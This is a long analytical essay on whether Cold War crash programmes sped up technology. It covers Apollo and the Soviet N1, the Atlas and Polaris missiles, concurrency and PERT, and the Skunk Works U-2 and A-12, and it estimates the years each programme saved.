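The engineers disagreed for a year about how to reach the Moon. One option was to build a huge new rocket, the Nova, to send the whole ship straight to the surface and back. Another was to launch several smaller rockets and assemble or refuel the ship in Earth orbit. A third, lunar orbit rendezvous, was to send a mother ship and a light lander to the Moon on a single rocket. The mother ship would stay in lunar orbit with the fuel for the journey home, so only the lander would have to land and take off again. This saved enough weight for one Saturn V to launch the mission. The drawback was that the returning crew had to dock with the mother ship a quarter of a million miles from help, and in 1961 nobody had yet docked two spacecraft.

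John Houbolt, a NASA engineer, argued for lunar orbit rendezvous in letters to the agency's general manager, Robert Seamans, in May and November 1961. NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous* reprints the letters and describes the spacecraft designers' initial scepticism. Von Braun preferred Earth orbit rendezvous but gave way at the end of an all-day meeting on 7 June 1962, in remarks preserved as *Concluding Remarks by Dr. Werner von Braun about Mode Selection*. The programme could then move to final designs. Lunar orbit rendezvous looked like the surest way to meet the deadline. The episode gives some support to people who praise small groups with room to dissent, though letting Houbolt write his letters took almost no money.

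The deadline also changed how NASA tested its rockets. Von Braun's engineers were used to flying a new first stage with dummy upper stages and adding live ones on later flights. George Mueller, who took charge of human spaceflight in 1963, ordered them to fly the complete Saturn V from the first launch. He came from the missile programmes, which also gave Apollo much of its systems management. The first Saturn V flew well in November 1967. On the second, in April 1968, two engines cut out early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA still put a crew on the third Saturn V, and they orbited the Moon that December.

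Eisenhower's science advisers had expected a far slower programme. They assumed that crews would not fly until roughly the 25th flight of the smaller Saturn and the 17th of its successor, and they doubted that even this many flights would prove the rockets reliable. Their date of 1975 for a landing rested on a rule of thumb that the big Moon rocket would run seven years behind the first Saturn, so that it would reach the stage Saturn had reached in 1961 by 1968. The Saturn V first flew six years after the first Saturn, so the crash programme gained only about a year on that part of the schedule. It gained much more between the Saturn V's first flight and the landing, which NASA achieved in 20 months, on its sixth Saturn V, rather than the roughly seven years the advisers' assumptions implied.

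The comparison is rough, because the advisers called their own projections beyond 1970 crude and had the larger Nova rocket in mind. Still, it suggests that NASA saved more time by needing a smaller rocket and fewer test flights than by building faster. Money made it much safer to fly fewer tests, because it had paid for stands in Alabama and Mississippi where NASA could fire complete stages on the ground before flying them.

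### The time saved

If Congress had funded NASA's existing plan at a steady pace, and the plan had kept to schedule, Americans would have landed on the Moon between 1970 and 1975, one to six years later than they did. But the plan might have run late, as Apollo did. Apollo's first target was six years away, and the landing took eight. If the slower plan had overrun in the same proportion, the landing would have come between about 1973 and 1980, which means Apollo saved roughly four to eleven years. This estimate is a guess based on Apollo's own delay.

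There is good support for the larger claim that without the programme nobody would have landed on the Moon for decades. Eisenhower had refused to fund a landing, and scientists weren't asking for one. *Success Factors in Human Space Programs* (Jones, 2015) cites a poll in which 110 of 113 scientists saw no reason to rush a man to the Moon. Throughout the 1960s, except around the time of the landing, most Americans told pollsters that Apollo was not worth its cost. Presidents announced returns to the Moon in 1989 and 2004, when the United States had no rival to beat, and both plans were abandoned when the estimates reached about $500 billion. Jones, a NASA engineer, concludes that governments start and sustain crash programmes on this scale only under urgent political necessity.

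More than half a century later, Apollo is still the only programme to have landed people on the Moon, as Dreier (2026) notes in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. He expects NASA's current attempt, Artemis, to have spent about $105 billion by its first landing, planned for 2028, compared with about $290 billion for Apollo by its own first landing. If people would not have landed until 2028 without Apollo, the programme brought the first landing forward by 59 years.

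That figure is too generous, because Apollo itself influenced what happened after 1969. Once the Americans had won, other governments had less to gain from trying to reach the Moon. Without Kennedy's speech, some later Soviet success might have pushed another president into the same race.

A more basic reply is that if no one would otherwise have paid for a landing, Apollo bought the landing rather than accelerating it. The decades still count under a literal definition of the counterfactual date, but a sponsor can't use them to estimate how much time money can save on a technology that others are already trying to build. For that estimate, it is better to compare Apollo with the same landing at a steadier pace, which makes the four to eleven years the more useful figure.

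### What the hurry cost

On 27 January 1967 a fire in an Apollo capsule killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The sealed cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained a lot of flammable material, and its hatch opened inwards. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968. According to Jones, the review board recommended that NASA put safety above the schedule, and the agency's engineers took this seriously.

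It is hard to say how far the hurry was to blame for the fire. NASA had used pure oxygen in its earlier capsules without a fatal fire. But managers had accepted a spacecraft with many known faults because time was short, and a programme with no deadline would probably not have done the same. Engineers redesigned the capsule while others went on preparing the Saturn V, so the fire delayed the programme less than the gap between crewed flights suggests.

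The government also abandoned most of what it had built. President Nixon cancelled the last three landings, and nobody went back after December 1972. In its budget request the following year, NASA said that Apollo had met its objectives and needed no more money. The last Saturn V flew in 1973.

An essay in The New Atlantis blames this on the way the race began. Before 1961 the Air Force and NASA had been flying the X-15, a rocket plane they expected to lead to reusable orbital craft. That would have taken too long, so NASA adapted single-use missiles and then built a giant single-use rocket. On this view Apollo got people to the Moon sooner but delayed cheap, routine spaceflight, because it left behind large government centres that politicians wanted to keep busy. The second half of the argument is weaker. Nobody knows whether the planes would have worked, and the mostly reusable space shuttle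 turned out very expensive, though the essay blames Apollo's influence for that too. Still, the essay is right that a programme can bring one technology forward while setting back a more useful one.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government did not commit itself to a landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. By then NASA was spending at 70 per cent of its eventual peak. Until that point American officials were racing against a Soviet landing programme that had not been formally approved, and they had no way of knowing this. The builders of the atomic bomb had similarly raced against a German project that had already stalled. Logsdon left Soviet planning out of his 1970 history and hoped that someone in the Soviet Union might one day write about it. Soviet officials denied until 1989 that they had been in the race.

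Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind the first satellite and Gagarin's flight, had been planning a giant rocket called the N1 since about 1960, with little money and no settled purpose. He had thought of it as a launcher for space stations and expeditions to Mars. His engineers had to raise its payload capacity from about 75 tonnes to about 95 to land a cosmonaut on the Moon with a single launch, using lunar orbit rendezvous as the Americans did.

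Korolev also had to compete for resources with other design bureaus, state organisations each led by a powerful chief designer. The leadership gave Vladimir Chelomei's bureau the job of flying cosmonauts round the Moon, on a different rocket, while Korolev's bureau worked on the landing. Valentin Glushko, the country's foremost rocket engine designer, wanted the N1 to use toxic propellants that can be stored at room temperature. Korolev refused, so Glushko would not build its engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were efficient but small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them, where the Saturn V had five. Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over.

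Several Soviet bureaus worked on the Moon, but this only superficially resembled the parallel approaches that Nelson recommended, because the leadership divided a limited budget among rockets for different missions and was slow to drop any of them. Soviet spending is uncertain. The published totals run to a few billion roubles, and no exchange rate of the time converts them sensibly. Most estimates put it at a fraction of Apollo's cost.

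The shortage of money and time harmed testing most. Korolev's bureau never built a stand that could fire the complete first stage, so all 30 engines never ran together before a launch. Each engine could fire only once without an overhaul, so the engineers tested samples from each batch and flew engines that had never been fired.

All four N1 launches failed while the first stage was still firing. In February 1969 a fire in the tail ended the first flight after about 70 seconds. On 3 July 1969 the second rocket fell back moments after lift-off and wrecked its launch pad, less than three weeks before the Apollo 11 landing. The third spun out of control in June 1971. The fourth flew for 107 seconds in November 1972 and broke up just before the first stage was due to shut down. The Soviet leadership stopped the programme in 1974, when two improved rockets were almost ready to fly.

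The two programmes are enough to refute the simplest version of the claim, that a mission alone guarantees success. The Soviet Union had a famous goal, a frightening rival and one of the most gifted rocket designers alive, but it never landed anyone on the Moon. Its programme started later than Apollo, had less money, split its work among quarrelling designers, lost its leader and skipped the main ground test. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences decided the outcome, especially since some of them were connected. A richer programme that began in 1961, for example, could have afforded the stand needed for the ground test.

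Both sides took the shortcut of flying the complete rocket from the first launch. NASA had already fired whole stages on the ground, while Soviet engineers used flights to learn what ground tests would have shown them. Even so, the Soviet N1 rocket was getting further, and a few more launches might have made it work. If so, the Soviet programme was late rather than hopeless, but its sponsor lost interest once the race was over.

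### Effects outside the space industry

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) is the most careful attempt to measure whether Apollo sped up technology in the wider economy. The two economists had to allow for the fact that NASA gave its contracts to firms that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown quickly without a Moon programme. Simply comparing firms with and without contracts could therefore credit NASA with growth that would have happened anyway.

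Kantor and Whalley addressed this problem by defining space technology according to what the Soviet Union was doing. Soviet engineers had chosen their technologies to suit the demands of spaceflight and their own country's strengths, so the choices had little to do with which American firms were about to prosper. The CIA had described Soviet space capabilities in regular intelligence estimates, which have since been declassified. Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for the technical terms in these documents, then scored every industry in every county by how close its earlier inventions came to what spaceflight would need.

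The study follows output and jobs in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. It classes a county's industry as highly capable if it scored above the median. The estimate combines three comparisons: growth before and after the race began, highly capable places with others, and space industries with the rest of manufacturing. The space industries were transport equipment and electronics, which received nearly 90 per cent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors. Before the race, the highly capable places were not growing noticeably faster than the others, so the later gap probably comes from the extra money.

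In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the favoured industries gained 35 to 50 per cent in employment, capital and value added (the value of output less the cost of materials). But other industries in the same county did not gain, and neither did neighbouring counties. The firms grew without becoming much more productive, and the results were about the same in the early 1990s, when slow-acting benefits should have appeared.

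Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents, a multiplier of about 0.3. The multiplier for ordinary government spending is usually 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University, where Kantor teaches. The estimate of 0.3 is less solid than the other findings, because the 2023 draft of the same study put the multiplier at 1.6, about five times as high. The draft also called the effects on the space industries "meaningful", while the published version calls them "only modest". Neither version found technological spillovers to neighbouring firms.

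Kantor's explanation is that the engineers combined existing ideas, and that the race "just sped up the development of those ideas". This counts in favour of mission-driven funding as a way to bring technologies forward, since the aim was to speed things up. Whalley concludes that a government should judge a mission by how much it wants the mission accomplished.

The draft also states that the method leaves out NASA's spending at universities and in its own laboratories, and any gain outside manufacturing or outside the United States. A benefit that reached every county equally would also be hard to detect, because the method compares counties. Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are the obvious candidate for such a benefit.

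Two government projects bought most of the early chips. The MIT laboratory that designed Apollo's onboard computer chose them in 1962, when they were new and expensive, and for a time it was the largest customer in the country. The Air Force then ordered them in bulk for the guidance system of an improved version of its Minuteman nuclear missile. Government buyers took nearly all the chips made in 1962 and about half of those made in 1966, and over the same period the average price fell from around $50 to around $5. These orders gave manufacturers practice, and the strict requirements of both projects forced them to make reliable chips.

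Government purchases brought forward the cheap mass production of integrated circuits, but not their invention. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild had come up with the integrated circuit in 1958 and 1959, before there was a Moon programme. Private customers were buying more than half of all chips by 1967 and would presumably have started at some point without the government's help, so the gain was probably a few years. Apollo accounts for only part of that gain, because the Air Force would have wanted chips for its Minuteman missiles anyway.

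## The Atlas and Polaris missiles

The early forecasts for a Moon landing came from people arguing for or against the mission, and they differed by a decade. Two missiles of the 1950s offer better evidence. The armed forces had already scheduled Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile, and Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, when the government decided to speed them up. Their actual dates can therefore be compared with the dates officials had agreed for work at an ordinary pace.

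### Atlas before 1954

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes, and its warhead then coasts to the target. By 1946 the aircraft company Convair was working on a long-range ballistic missile for the Air Force. The Air Force expected winged missiles to come first and preferred the jet-powered Snark, which eventually served for four months in 1961, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*. The Air Force cancelled Convair's project in 1947 to save money. Convair continued at its own expense, working on steering and on separating the warhead from the rocket, according to the official historian Neufeld (1990).

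In December 1950 RAND reported that better engines and guidance had made long-range missiles feasible. The Air Force hired Convair again the next month, at first for a six-month, $500,000 study. The missile, soon named Atlas, had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles, with an even chance of landing within 1,500 feet of the target. The Air Force's research command thought Atlas could be ready by 1960 with enough money and priority, according to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*. Air Force headquarters wanted to develop the engines, guidance and other main parts before building a complete test missile. In 1953 the two sides compromised on a plan to finish development some time after 1964 and have Atlas in service by 1965.

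Pilots ran the Air Force and had little reason to welcome an unmanned weapon. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Historic Resource Study* lists their resistance among the causes of delay, along with tight budgets and quarrels between the services. Sceptics also had technical grounds for doubt, because such a heavy warhead needed an enormous rocket and the accuracy requirement was severe.

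The hydrogen bomb removed much of the difficulty of building an intercontinental missile. In 1952 the research command learned that weapon designers would soon cut the warhead's weight from 7,000 pounds to 3,000. A hydrogen bomb was also powerful enough to destroy its target even if the missile landed farther away. General Schriever heard about the successful American tests in March 1953, and within days he went to Princeton to ask the mathematician John von Neumann what they meant for missiles. The Soviet Union tested its own hydrogen device that August. Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, then set up a committee under von Neumann to review the missile programme. In February 1954 the committee reported that the Air Force could build an intercontinental missile within six years if it committed the necessary people, money and management. A separate RAND study agreed, and in May the Air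 Force gave Atlas its highest priority.

The research command had expected the missile to take nine years, from about 1951 to 1960, while von Neumann's committee expected it to take six. Both estimates came from enthusiasts, but they suggest that advances in bombs and engines had removed perhaps three years of work before the crash programme began.

### Schriever's organisation

Schriever took command of the new Western Development Division in August 1954. The committee had wanted something like the Manhattan Project, but he thought missiles were too complicated to be organised that way. According to the historian Stephen Johnson in *The Secret of Apollo*, the Air Force normally made one manufacturer responsible for a whole weapon, but Schriever doubted that Convair had the necessary skill in electronics and guidance. He instead hired a new firm of scientists and engineers, Ramo-Wooldridge,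 to direct the manufacturers' technical work.

Ramo-Wooldridge soon justified the choice. Its engineers, working with government weapon scientists, found that a blunt nose cone would weigh about 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. A lighter nose cone needs a much smaller rocket, so the missile's weight fell from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. This is good evidence that a small expert group can achieve a lot, although the firm's staff on the missile programme grew from 170 in 1954 to 5,182 by the end of 1960.

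Schriever also freed the programme from most of its reviewers. In 1955 he showed Gardner that building a test facility required 38 separate approvals. The two men helped to form a committee to simplify the process, and Schriever later admitted filling it with people "who would come up with the right answers". The new rules cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to 10, by Neufeld's count, and let Schriever run the programme from a single annual plan. By 1958 officials had reduced the lead time for industrial facilities from 251 days to 43. Although cutting paperwork cost little, the programme as a whole was expensive. Gardner said, "We have to buy time with money," and Johnson describes Schriever driving the programme at full speed with little regard for cost.

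Schriever spent some of that money on parallel approaches. In 1955 he won approval for a second intercontinental missile, the two-stage Titan, in case Atlas failed or ran late. He also hired second contractors for some of Atlas's parts, which gave him a reserve and put pressure on the original contractors. Under the plan of October 1957, however, the first Titans would be ready in November 1961, more than two years after the first Atlas missiles. If Atlas had failed, Titan would have shortened the delay but not prevented it. When officials looked for savings in 1956, Schriever argued that cancelling Titan would also delay Atlas, because the two programmes shared subsystem tests.

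### Concurrency and its price

Between the world wars, the Army bought aircraft in fixed stages. A manufacturer built a prototype, the Army tested it and asked for changes, and the manufacturer built a second prototype for more tests. Production began only after those tests, and the squadrons worked out maintenance and training once they had the aircraft. This sequence could not work for missiles because every test flight used one up, so Schriever needed a production line just to carry out the tests.

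Under concurrency, the stages of the work overlapped much more. Because there was no settled design to bid on, Schriever's staff chose manufacturers for their general ability and had them start work under contracts that left the price to be agreed later. Convair began building missiles in February 1955 and delivered the first in August 1956. Builders started work on Atlas launch facilities in May 1957, a month before the missile's first test flight. The Air Force chose its first operational base that August. In January 1958 Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, took over the training of missile units. The model those units would operate, the Atlas D, did not begin test flights until April 1959.

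The haste first caused trouble in the accounts. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often persuaded manufacturers in person to change designs, leaving no contractual record. When officials came to settle the contracts, the paperwork didn't match what the companies had done, and the overruns exceeded any planned funding. A committee found in 1956 that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations".

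By 1959 Congress was asking why the services had paid so much for missiles that failed more than half the time. That spring three Atlas Ds in a row exploded within three minutes of launch, according to the National Park Service's *Atlas ICBM*. Engineers responded with stricter inspection, more testing and formal control of design changes. Johnson argues that these methods produced missiles at a high but predictable cost, and that the space programmes learned from them that paying to ensure success was cheaper than failing.

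An Atlas D finally flew successfully on 28 July 1959, and the Air Force deployed three Atlas Ds in California on 31 October. The missiles were unreliable, and from November 1960 the Air Force spent nine months on a programme called Golden Ram to improve the crews' training, procedures and technical documents. The San Diego Air and Space Museum's *Operational readiness brief deployment then stand down* reports that Schriever would not declare the programme a success until five launches in a row had succeeded, the last two without Convair's help. All 13 Atlas squadrons were operational by Christmas 1962.

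One investigation of the period, quoted by Neufeld, concluded that concurrency had "saved a great deal of time" and was justified. The Air Force took almost two and a half years from the start of work on launch facilities to the first deployment. If it had waited for the successful flight of July 1959 before starting that work, the first missiles would have been in place around the end of 1961, a few months after Golden Ram ended. Concurrency therefore saved about two years, but for most of that time the missiles might not have worked. They may still have deterred an attack, since an enemy could not count on their failing.

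### Polaris

The Navy had no ballistic missile programme until 1955, when a committee advising President Eisenhower recommended basing medium-range missiles at sea as well as on land. That November the Navy created the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, outside its existing bureaus, to adapt the Army's Jupiter missile. According to *SLBM*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the Army and Navy planned to have a version for surface ships ready for evaluation by January 1960 and one for submarines by January 1965. Jupiter's liquid fuel was dangerous to store and handle at sea. A solid-fuel version looked possible, but it would weigh 160,000 pounds, and an 8,500-ton submarine could carry only four.

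A lighter warhead again helped make a smaller missile possible. At a Navy study in the summer of 1956, the physicist Edward Teller asked why anyone would put a 1958 warhead in a 1965 weapon. He predicted that designers could make a much lighter one-megaton warhead within five years. Meanwhile, two researchers had found that solid fuel gave more thrust for its weight if they added far more aluminium powder than the textbook limit, and engineers at MIT were shrinking the guidance equipment. Together these advances suggested that a missile of about 30,000 pounds was feasible, and the Navy could eventually fit 16 into each submarine.

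The Secretary of Defense approved Polaris in December 1956. The missile was due in service in 1963, with full capability by 1965, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the government moved the date for Polaris to the end of 1960.

Raborn's office developed the missile, guidance, navigation, launcher and submarine at the same time. Its engineers decided early how the parts would fit together so that each team could work without waiting for the others. This committed them to the main dimensions before anyone had tested the whole system, and they still met unexpected problems inside the missile. On an early test flight, the second stage overheated and failed. Engineers covered the front of the stage with continuous insulation, which probably then stopped its vents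 from opening. The vents were supposed to cut the thrust once the warhead separated, and without them the stage kept going and bumped into the warhead. FAS's *Polaris A1* reports that engineers fixed this by scoring the insulation around each vent so that it would break.

To meet the new date, the Navy settled for a less capable missile. It had aimed for a range of 1,500 nautical miles, but most accounts give the first model, the A1, a range of about 1,200, and FAS puts it nearer 1,000. The shorter range forced submarines closer to the enemy coast and left them less sea to hide in. At full range, half the warheads would land more than 900 metres from the target, which *Lockheed UGM-27 Polaris* calls poor accuracy. Each warhead had an explosive force of 600 kilotons, well short of Teller's megaton. The missile could destroy a city but was unsuitable for attacking protected missile sites.

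The Navy developed the 1,500-mile A2 alongside the A1, so it had only postponed the longer range. A Navy memorandum from April 1960, held by the National Security Archive, contained a reply for use with critics who pointed out that test missiles had flown only 800 miles. The reply was that those missiles carried heavy instruments.

On 20 July 1960, the submarine USS George Washington fired two Polaris missiles from under water within three hours. It left on the first patrol on 15 November carrying 16 missiles, slightly ahead of the new date and just under four years after the programme's approval.

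### The years saved

| Missile | Date planned at an ordinary pace | Date planned after Sputnik | First deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 1965 | July 1959 | October 1959, with 3 missiles |
| Polaris | 1963, with full capability by 1965 | December 1960 | November 1960, with 16 missiles |

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the Polaris warhead, says that the missile entered service five years early. That figure compares the first patrol with the planned date for full capability. Compared with the planned first deployment in 1963, the missile was two to three years early. Before Sputnik, the switch from Jupiter to Polaris had already brought the submarine missile forward from 1965 to 1963, thanks to better fuel, guidance and warheads. The Navy retired the A1, the first version of Polaris, by October 1965, before the original plan would have delivered a full force.

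Atlas was first deployed more than five years earlier than the ordinary plan had scheduled. The gap falls to about three and a half years if it is measured to the end of Golden Ram, when crews could launch the missile dependably. A slower programme would also have benefited from the lighter warhead and might have finished ahead of schedule, although large projects more often run late. Three to five years seems a fair estimate of the time saved. Planners had written the ordinary Atlas and Polaris schedules for a government that already wanted the missiles, so these figures measure the effect of hurrying better than any estimate for Apollo or the atomic bomb.

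Atlas did less well against another deadline. In December 1955 the Air Force ordered 120 long-range missiles on three bases by January 1960, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ten Crucial Years’ Highlights of the USAF Missile Program*, but just before that date it had only three Atlas missiles in place. The crash programme was much better at producing the first few missiles quickly than at building a full force.

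### What later managers copied

The Navy itself attributed the speed of Polaris to the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which Raborn's office had invented. Managers using PERT break a project into tasks, estimate how long each will take and find the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date. They can then put extra effort where it will bring that date forward. *SP Plus PERT Gave Polaris Its Spurt* (1960), in the sailors' magazine *All Hands*, celebrated the method before the first patrol had left port, and PERT became famous around the world.

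The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky found in *The Polaris System Development* (1972) that PERT was as much a way to protect the programme from outside interference as a tool for running it. Officials who saw an impressive planning system had less reason to send in their own inspectors. In *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution* (2012), Engwall reads the book as showing that PERT never played the role in Polaris that people usually claim, and complains that project management research has mostly ignored this finding.

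Sapolsky gives much of the credit to politics. Raborn and his allies were skilled at handling the bureaucracies that could have denied the programme resources or taken it over. The Navy's two main weapons bureaus had fought over the missile, and a separate office under Raborn kept it out of their control. The head of the Navy, Admiral Arleigh Burke, wrote that he wanted to know at once if Raborn ran into any difficulty. Schriever won his independence in much the same way, through Gardner and eventually the President. If Sapolsky is right, political protection mattered more than the charts, and an organisation that copies only the charts is unlikely to get the same results.

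Lenfle and Loch, in *Lost Roots*, make a related complaint about project management as a whole. Its founding projects, they argue, set goals beyond what was then possible and reached them by running parallel trials and revising designs through trial and error. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, pushed his department towards clear specifications at the start and formal approval before each phase. NASA and the professional bodies turned this into the standard method. Later managers inherited these controls without the parallel trials, and the method now suits projects of moderate novelty better than truly uncertain ones. Experienced managers in Lenfle and Loch's seminars "react with distaste" when they hear how the Manhattan Project worked, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management*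 (2020).

The history of Atlas supports only part of this argument. Schriever's engineers adopted many of the controls before McNamara took office, because their informal methods had led to missiles that exploded and bills they could not pay. The complaint about losing parallel trials is more persuasive, but some of the duplication in the 1950s came from rivalry between the services and had little to do with managing uncertainty. In late 1957 the government ordered both the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, two medium-range missiles for much the same job, although the Air Force protested that this wasted time and money.

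### The missile gap

Fear of a Soviet lead drove increases in the missile budget. Von Neumann's committee had considered the possibility that the Soviet Union was somewhat ahead, and a RAND analyst warned that losing the race would be catastrophic. After Sputnik, many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet advantage in long-range missiles. *The Origin of the APL Strategic Systems Department* recounts that the United States responded by speeding up all its ballistic missile programmes and giving Polaris the highest national priority.

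The Soviet Union did lead in rocketry when it launched Sputnik on an intercontinental missile, as the Atlas test model could then fly only 600 miles. But there was no missile gap, because the Soviet Union put very few of these missiles into service over the next few years and the United States soon had many more.

The months before Sputnik help to separate the effect of Soviet rivalry from the effect of funding. The Soviet threat was as great in early 1957 as it was at the end of the year, and American officials took it seriously, but the administration wanted to balance the budget. Schriever's division had to reduce its request for the 1958 fiscal year from $1.67 billion to $1.34 billion. Officials then cut the contractors' overtime from 13.8 per cent of working hours to 8 per cent and lowered Titan's priority. Missile development slowed, according to a U.S. Space Force history. Sputnik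 taught the engineers little about building rockets, but it made such savings politically impossible. On 5 October 1957, the day after the launch, the Secretary of Defense approved a firm schedule for deploying Atlas and Titan, and much more money followed. Neufeld suspects that defence officials already knew about the Soviet missiles and were less surprised than people have assumed.

A rival can also affect the work directly. Schriever's staff commonly worked ten-hour days, six days a week, and many believed the country's survival depended on their work. The Air Force accepted that its first missiles would have "certain marginal technical features", and the Navy accepted a shorter range, because both preferred an imperfect weapon now to a good one later. Accepting these limits saved time, which a larger budget alone might not have done.

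Still, the missiles depended on advances that fear of the Soviet Union could not produce on demand, including the lighter warhead, the blunt nose cone and better solid fuel. The rivalry had also contributed to these advances, but years earlier, when the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 led the United States to fund work on a hydrogen bomb. The Air Force had domestic rivals too, and it revived Convair's missile in 1951 partly because it feared losing ground to the Army and Navy, which had their own missile projects. In both programmes, rivalry mainly secured money, priority and a tolerance for imperfect weapons, and it could do so even when officials were wrong about how far ahead the rival was.

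## Small teams: the Skunk Works, CORONA and ARPA's computing office

Schriever's technical staff soon grew into the thousands, so the missile programmes can't show whether teams that stay small work faster. Three other Cold War efforts are better evidence. The Skunk Works, Lockheed's workshop for secret aircraft, designed the U-2 spy plane with a few dozen engineers. A small office in the CIA then managed CORONA, the first satellite programme to bring back photographs of the Soviet Union. A handful of officials at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon research funder, paid for much of early computer science, including the ARPANET.

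### The U-2

In 1954 the United States knew very little about Soviet bombers and missiles. Few agents could get in or out of the Soviet Union, and Soviet fighters had been attacking planes that flew near the border since 1950. Kelly Johnson, who ran the Skunk Works, had proposed a jet-powered glider that could take photographs from 70,000 feet, higher than the fighters could reach, but the Air Force turned it down.

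*The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992), the CIA's own history, describes how a committee of six rescued the design. Its chairman, Edwin Land, had invented the instant camera and liked "taxicab committees", his term for groups small enough to fit into one taxi. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, didn't want the project either, so Land went to President Eisenhower. Eisenhower approved it on 24 November 1954 and gave it to the CIA, partly to keep it out of the Pentagon's bureaucracy.

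By 3 December Johnson had taken 25 engineers off other Lockheed projects, but could not tell their supervisors why. According to the CIA's *Developing the U-2*, a fuller release of one chapter of the same history, the project staff later grew to 81 and the working week rose from 45 hours to 65. Lockheed delivered the first aircraft to a dry lake in Nevada on 25 July 1955. A week later, just over eight months after Eisenhower's approval, it left the ground by accident during a fast taxi test. The U-2 was ready for operations in June 1956 and made its first flight over the Soviet Union in July.

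The contract set a price of $22.5 million for 20 aircraft. Lockheed charged $18,977,597, including its profit, or less than $1 million each. The Air Force supplied the engines separately, so the total cost was higher, but a final price 16 per cent below the contract is still rare for a new military aircraft.

The eight months don't count substantial earlier work. Johnson had designed the aircraft before anyone agreed to buy it, and its engine was already in production for bombers and fighters. The CIA's historians say that only the wings and tail were unique, and that Lockheed made the rest with the tools it used for its F-104 fighter. The aviation historian Chris Pocock doubts this in comments published alongside the history in Richelson (2013), *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*. He points out that a change of engine had already forced Lockheed to reshape the rear fuselage. Even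 so, Johnson was working from a familiar aircraft and didn't need a new kind of engine or metal.

The camera could have delayed the project. James Baker, the Harvard astronomer who designed it, needed almost a year to build a working model, but Johnson had promised an aircraft in eight months. Baker therefore adapted an existing Air Force camera for the first flights and brought in his own design later.

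### The rules that saved time

Much of the speed came from reducing delays. Johnson put his engineers and draftsmen within 50 feet of the assembly line. When a part didn't fit, the mechanics gathered round the drafting table and the engineers pencilled a correction on the drawing. Pedlow and Welzenbach say this usually took hours, while other projects might have needed days or weeks.

The customer's team was just as small. Richard Bissell, a former economics teacher who was Dulles's special assistant, ran the project from a headquarters with places for 25 people. He had his own contract, finance and security staff and reported directly to Dulles. He could commit up to $100,000 on his own authority and needed only Dulles's approval for more. At the time, Schriever needed dozens of approvals for a single test facility.

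Bissell could also draw on a fund that the CIA's director could spend without public accounts, which removed the need for competitive bidding. Lockheed had been working for almost three months when Bissell wrote a cheque for $1.25 million and posted it to Johnson's home. The formal contract followed in March.

The Air Force normally issued detailed technical specifications, but the CIA's contract specified what the aircraft had to do and let Johnson decide how. He used this freedom to save weight. The U-2 could withstand only the stresses expected of a transport aircraft. Three bolts held the tail on, and the landing gear weighed 208 pounds.

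Some of these savings made the aircraft more dangerous for pilots. The early aircraft had no ejection seat, and gusts at lower altitudes could break up the airframe. Three U-2s crashed fatally in 1956, and investigators suspected faults in the pilots' oxygen and pressure equipment in several of the early accidents. Insisting on a sturdier aircraft would have delayed its delivery.

The effort was also larger than the size of the team suggests. The plan for 1955 provided for 357 people once the U-2 was in service, more than two-thirds of them at bases abroad. That figure excludes Lockheed's factory workers and many of the Air Force staff who supported the flights. Shell had to develop a fuel that wouldn't boil away at high altitude, and making it used up ingredients of the company's fly spray, causing a national shortage. Johnson's 25 engineers could move quickly because a large industry was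 ready to supply whatever they asked for.

### The A-12

The CIA had expected the U-2 to fly safely over the Soviet Union for two years at most, and Soviet radar tracked it from the first mission. In 1956 Bissell began looking for a successor. The result was the A-12, meant to fly above 90,000 feet at more than three times the speed of sound. Johnson accepted the job on condition that he could work exactly as he had on the U-2, according to *Archangel*, a history by the CIA's chief historian (Robarge 2012). The A-12 is therefore an unusually good test of the rules, because the chief engineer, the customer and the working method were all the same as on the U-2.

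Pedlow and Welzenbach put the Skunk Works crew for the A-12 at only 50 in the spring of 1959, when it began building a full-scale model for radar tests. The CIA authorised construction of the aircraft in January 1960, and Lockheed promised the first one for May 1961. It made its first official flight on 30 April 1962, almost a year late. Weaker substitute engines limited it to half its intended speed. The planned engines arrived in January 1963, and the A-12 first flew at three times the speed of sound that July.

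| | U-2 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Design team near the start | 25 engineers | about 50 people |
| Later workforce | 81 project staff | nearly 8,000 workers, including those building variants |
| Go-ahead to first flight | 8 months | 27 months |
| First agreed price, without engines | $22.5m for 20 aircraft | $96.6m for 12 aircraft |
| Later price | $19.0m for 20 aircraft | $161.2m for 10 aircraft, and still rising |
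| First mission | mid-1956 | May 1967 |

The workforce figures aren't quite comparable, because the 8,000 includes people in the factory and the 81 apparently doesn't. But the price of each A-12 doubled, from about $8 million to $16 million, before the first one flew.

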